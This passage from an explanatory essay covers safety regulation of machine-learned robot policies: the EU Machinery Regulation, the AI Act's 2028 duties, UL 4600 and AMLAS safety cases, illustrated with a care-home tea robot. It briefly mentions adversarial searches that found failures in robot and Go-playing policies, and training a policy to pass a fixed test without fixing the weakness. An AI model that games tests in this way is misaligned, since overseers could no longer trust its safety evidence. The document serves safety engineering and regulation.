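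The regulation does not define "self-evolving", as the certification company Intertek (2025) points out. The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the care home, but on a narrow reading it excludes a frozen network, which never changes. The recital that explains the rule suggests a broader reading, because it exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and nobody programmed a trained network's responses. Intertek also thinks the term covers more than many technologists would assume. The broader reading makes more sense for safety, because freezing a network does not make its response to an unfamiliar posture easier to predict.

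The answer matters more for the tea robot's sensors than for its policy, because the rule covers only software that ensures a safety function. If a conventional scanner and override protect people and the policy only carries tea, the policy needs no third-party assessment, however it learned. A network that recognises people so that the arm can stop may need one. The law therefore gives makers a good reason to keep machine learning out of the override. It also means the policy might not be examined by anyone outside the company, even though it determines how often the override has to act.

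Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. No machine, self-evolving or not, may let anything it holds fall. Taken literally, this means that the tea robot may never drop a cup. Under the regulation, however, if the state of the art makes an objective unachievable, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

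### The AI Act's duties arrive in 2028

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets detailed rules for high-risk AI. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) stopped most of these rules from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover matters such as risk management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

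EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational-risk organisation, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes, and that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the regulation. So for about eighteen months, makers will have to meet the regulation's general requirements without the AI-specific ones, and probably without much technical guidance on learned components.

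Even then, the tea robot's policy may not fall under the new requirements. The amended AI Act treats an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if its purpose is only convenience, which describes the policy well. But such a system counts as high-risk only if the product also needs a third-party assessment, and whether the robot needs one depends on what "self-evolving" means.

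### Standards for the argument itself

Fixed requirements suit machines whose hazards are well understood. For newer machines, the maker can write a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. The maker has to explain why the test results support the claim, not just list them, so that a critical reader can look for any step that doesn't follow.

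UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, sets out what a safety case must address. Its lead technical contributor, Philip Koopman, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're standardizing the safety case", as opposed to the product. The standard lists many topics, called prompts, for the maker to consider. The prompts in the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), concern light road vehicles, although many also suit other machines. A maker of tea robots would have to add hot drinks and frail residents to the list.

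The current scope of UL 4600, reproduced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. It also assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision, so a maker can't use the standard to argue that a nurse will step in whenever the robot makes a mistake.

AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, covers a single machine-learned component in more detail. Suppose the tea robot uses a network to detect hands. The developer first describes what the robot's overall safety requires of the network, then turns this into measurable requirements, such as the share of hands within half a metre that it must detect, including gloved hands and hands in dim light. In the next two stages, the developer justifies the training data and the training method. The developer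 then verifies the network on separate data and finally checks that it still meets its requirements as part of the robot. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument.

AMLAS depends on the requirements it starts from. If the analysis of the whole robot left out hands near the floor, the robot may run over somebody's fingers even if all six stages succeed. AMLAS is also easier to apply to a hand detector than to a VLA, because people can label the hands in an image but can't write down the correct movement for every scene and instruction.

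### A safety case for the tea robot

The maker might claim that the robot injures someone at most once in 100,000 handovers while serving tea in this day room. In a home that serves twenty cups a day, that would be at most about one injury every fourteen years.

The claim applies to one day room with a level floor, a wheeled robot running a named software version, lidded cups, and seated residents. It doesn't cover the corridor or the Christmas party.

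The argument assumes that the policy will sometimes choose bad actions, so it rests on a separate override:

| Step in the argument | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The override slows or stops the robot before it can hit anyone hard enough to injure them | Measured stopping distances and contact forces; calculated fault rates for the scanner and brakes |
| The policy can't send commands to the motors except through the override | Inspection of the wiring and software; tests with deliberately bad commands |
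| The robot can stop safely at any point in the handover | Test stops with a full cup |
| A dropped cup doesn't scald anyone | Drop tests; a limit on the tea's temperature |
| People stay within the limits that the override assumes | Recordings from the day room; adversarial testing; logs from robots in use |

The safety case should still include tests of the policy, because they show how often the override will have to act. It shouldn't rely on the runtime monitor's alarms to prevent injuries, since they may come too late, but a rise in alarms could show that conditions in the day room no longer resemble those in the tests.

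The last row has the weakest evidence. The maker can measure the brakes repeatedly, but nobody has measured how often a running child approaches a robot faster than the 1.6 metres per second assumed earlier for the separation distance. The robot's sensors could count such approaches, which would provide evidence much sooner than waiting for injuries. If a child runs up once in 200 handovers, the robot will record one about every ten days, and the maker will probably discover that the assumption is wrong before anyone gets hurt. The maker can then slow the robot down or make it keep a greater distance. Even an accurate count becomes outdated if people change how they behave around the robot, as the teenagers with the tray did.

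Another weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed key dangers, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was already safe. A partial remedy is to have a reviewer with no stake in the conclusion try to find flaws in the argument.

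### Must anyone test against people who adapt?

The standards and the regulation differ in the people and machines that they ask a maker to consider:

| Instrument | People and other machines considered |
|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Working adults in places that exclude the public |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Industrial workplaces, including misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee |
| Chinese humanoid standards | People near the robot, through the advised speed limit; the same simulated scenes for every maker |
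| EU Machinery Regulation | Foreseeable misuse and foreseeable malicious attempts; other machines that work with it as one system |
| UL 4600 | Pedestrians, teams of vehicles, foreseeable misuse and abuse, physical attacks |

The Machinery Regulation does not require tests against people who adapt to the robot. The scope of UL 4600, the contents list of ISO 10218-1 and the abstract of the ISO 25785-1 draft do not mention such tests. UL 4600 comes closest to requiring them, because a maker has to argue that a vehicle is safe despite abuse, and adversarial testing is an obvious source of evidence for that argument.

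The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". This could cover teenagers using a tray to confuse the robot, but the recital on malicious third parties treats them as a risk of digital technology, so the drafters probably had hackers in mind. Another recital limits non-compliance to conditions that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Lying on the floor in a contorted position is lawful but hard to predict. If a video of someone confusing the robot this way spread, the behaviour would become predictable, and the same robot might no longer comply.

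The regulation's rule on interactions between machines covers only machines that people have arranged to work as a unit. It therefore does not cover two delivery robots from different companies that meet in a narrow passage.

One argument for regulators requiring adversarial testing is that a list of hazards contains only what its writers thought of. No engineer would have listed an opponent lying on the ground as something that could make the humanoid runner fall over, but a search found this in about eight hours. Developers can also train a policy to pass any fixed test without removing the underlying weakness, as KataGo's developers did with the original ring attack. And if the law doesn't require a search, a careful maker pays for one while its competitors don't.

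On the other hand, a search for failures has no natural pass mark. A rule that accepted "no failures found" would reward makers for searching badly. But a strong search will nearly always find something, so a regulator that banned every robot with a known failure might have to ban them all. Cost also matters, since about 98% of machinery companies are small or medium-sized, according to the European Union. And if the override protects people whatever the policy does, testing the policy against adversaries may be a waste of effort.

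This last objection is a good reason to change the test's target, but not to drop the test. An adversary can attack the complete robot, including its override, and be rewarded only for injuries. A rule could specify how much computation the adversary's search must use, have an outside laboratory run it, and require a planted weakness to check that the search works. The maker would then have to explain each failure in the safety case instead of showing that there were none. This seems feasible in simulation, but it would be much harder to justify with real people because they would have to try to get hurt.

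### After an accident or an update

News reports didn't establish why the humanoid in Xinjiang kicked a boy. Investigators should have more evidence for machines sold under the new EU rules. The control system must keep a log of safety software versions for five years and, if it has self-evolving behaviour, a year of data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems. Authorities can request these records to check that the machine complies.

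But the decision data concern only the safety system. If the policy isn't part of that system, this rule doesn't require the maker to keep the policy's camera images. An investigator might learn that the override never acted, but not what images the policy had received. A sensible maker would save the decision data and the images whenever the robot touches somebody or stops suddenly.

A manufacturer that knows its product is dangerous must already inform the authorities. The AI Act's broader duty to report serious incidents should start to apply to machinery by August 2028, along with the Commission's new requirements. EU countries must also send the Commission accident data on the riskier categories of machinery so that it can revise the list of those categories. After the first report, they do this only every five years, during which a policy updated monthly would go through 60 versions.

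Updates rarely trigger a new conformity assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one after a "substantial modification", which can be digital. This is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and that makes certain new protections necessary, such as guards that require changes to the safety control system. A monthly policy update that the maker planned from the start doesn't meet this definition. The original risk assessment has to address planned updates, but it can't include test results for a network that nobody has trained yet. Retraining can also make a policy lose old abilities, as it did with the humanoid runner.

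A safety case is easier to maintain through policy updates if it records which evidence depends on which version. After an update to the tea robot's policy, the maker can keep the measured stopping distances, the wiring inspection and the drop tests. The maker has to repeat the adversarial tests and recalibrate anything set using runs of the old policy, such as the monitor's alarm threshold. The maker may also have to start a new count of how people approach the robot, because they may react differently if the robot moves differently.
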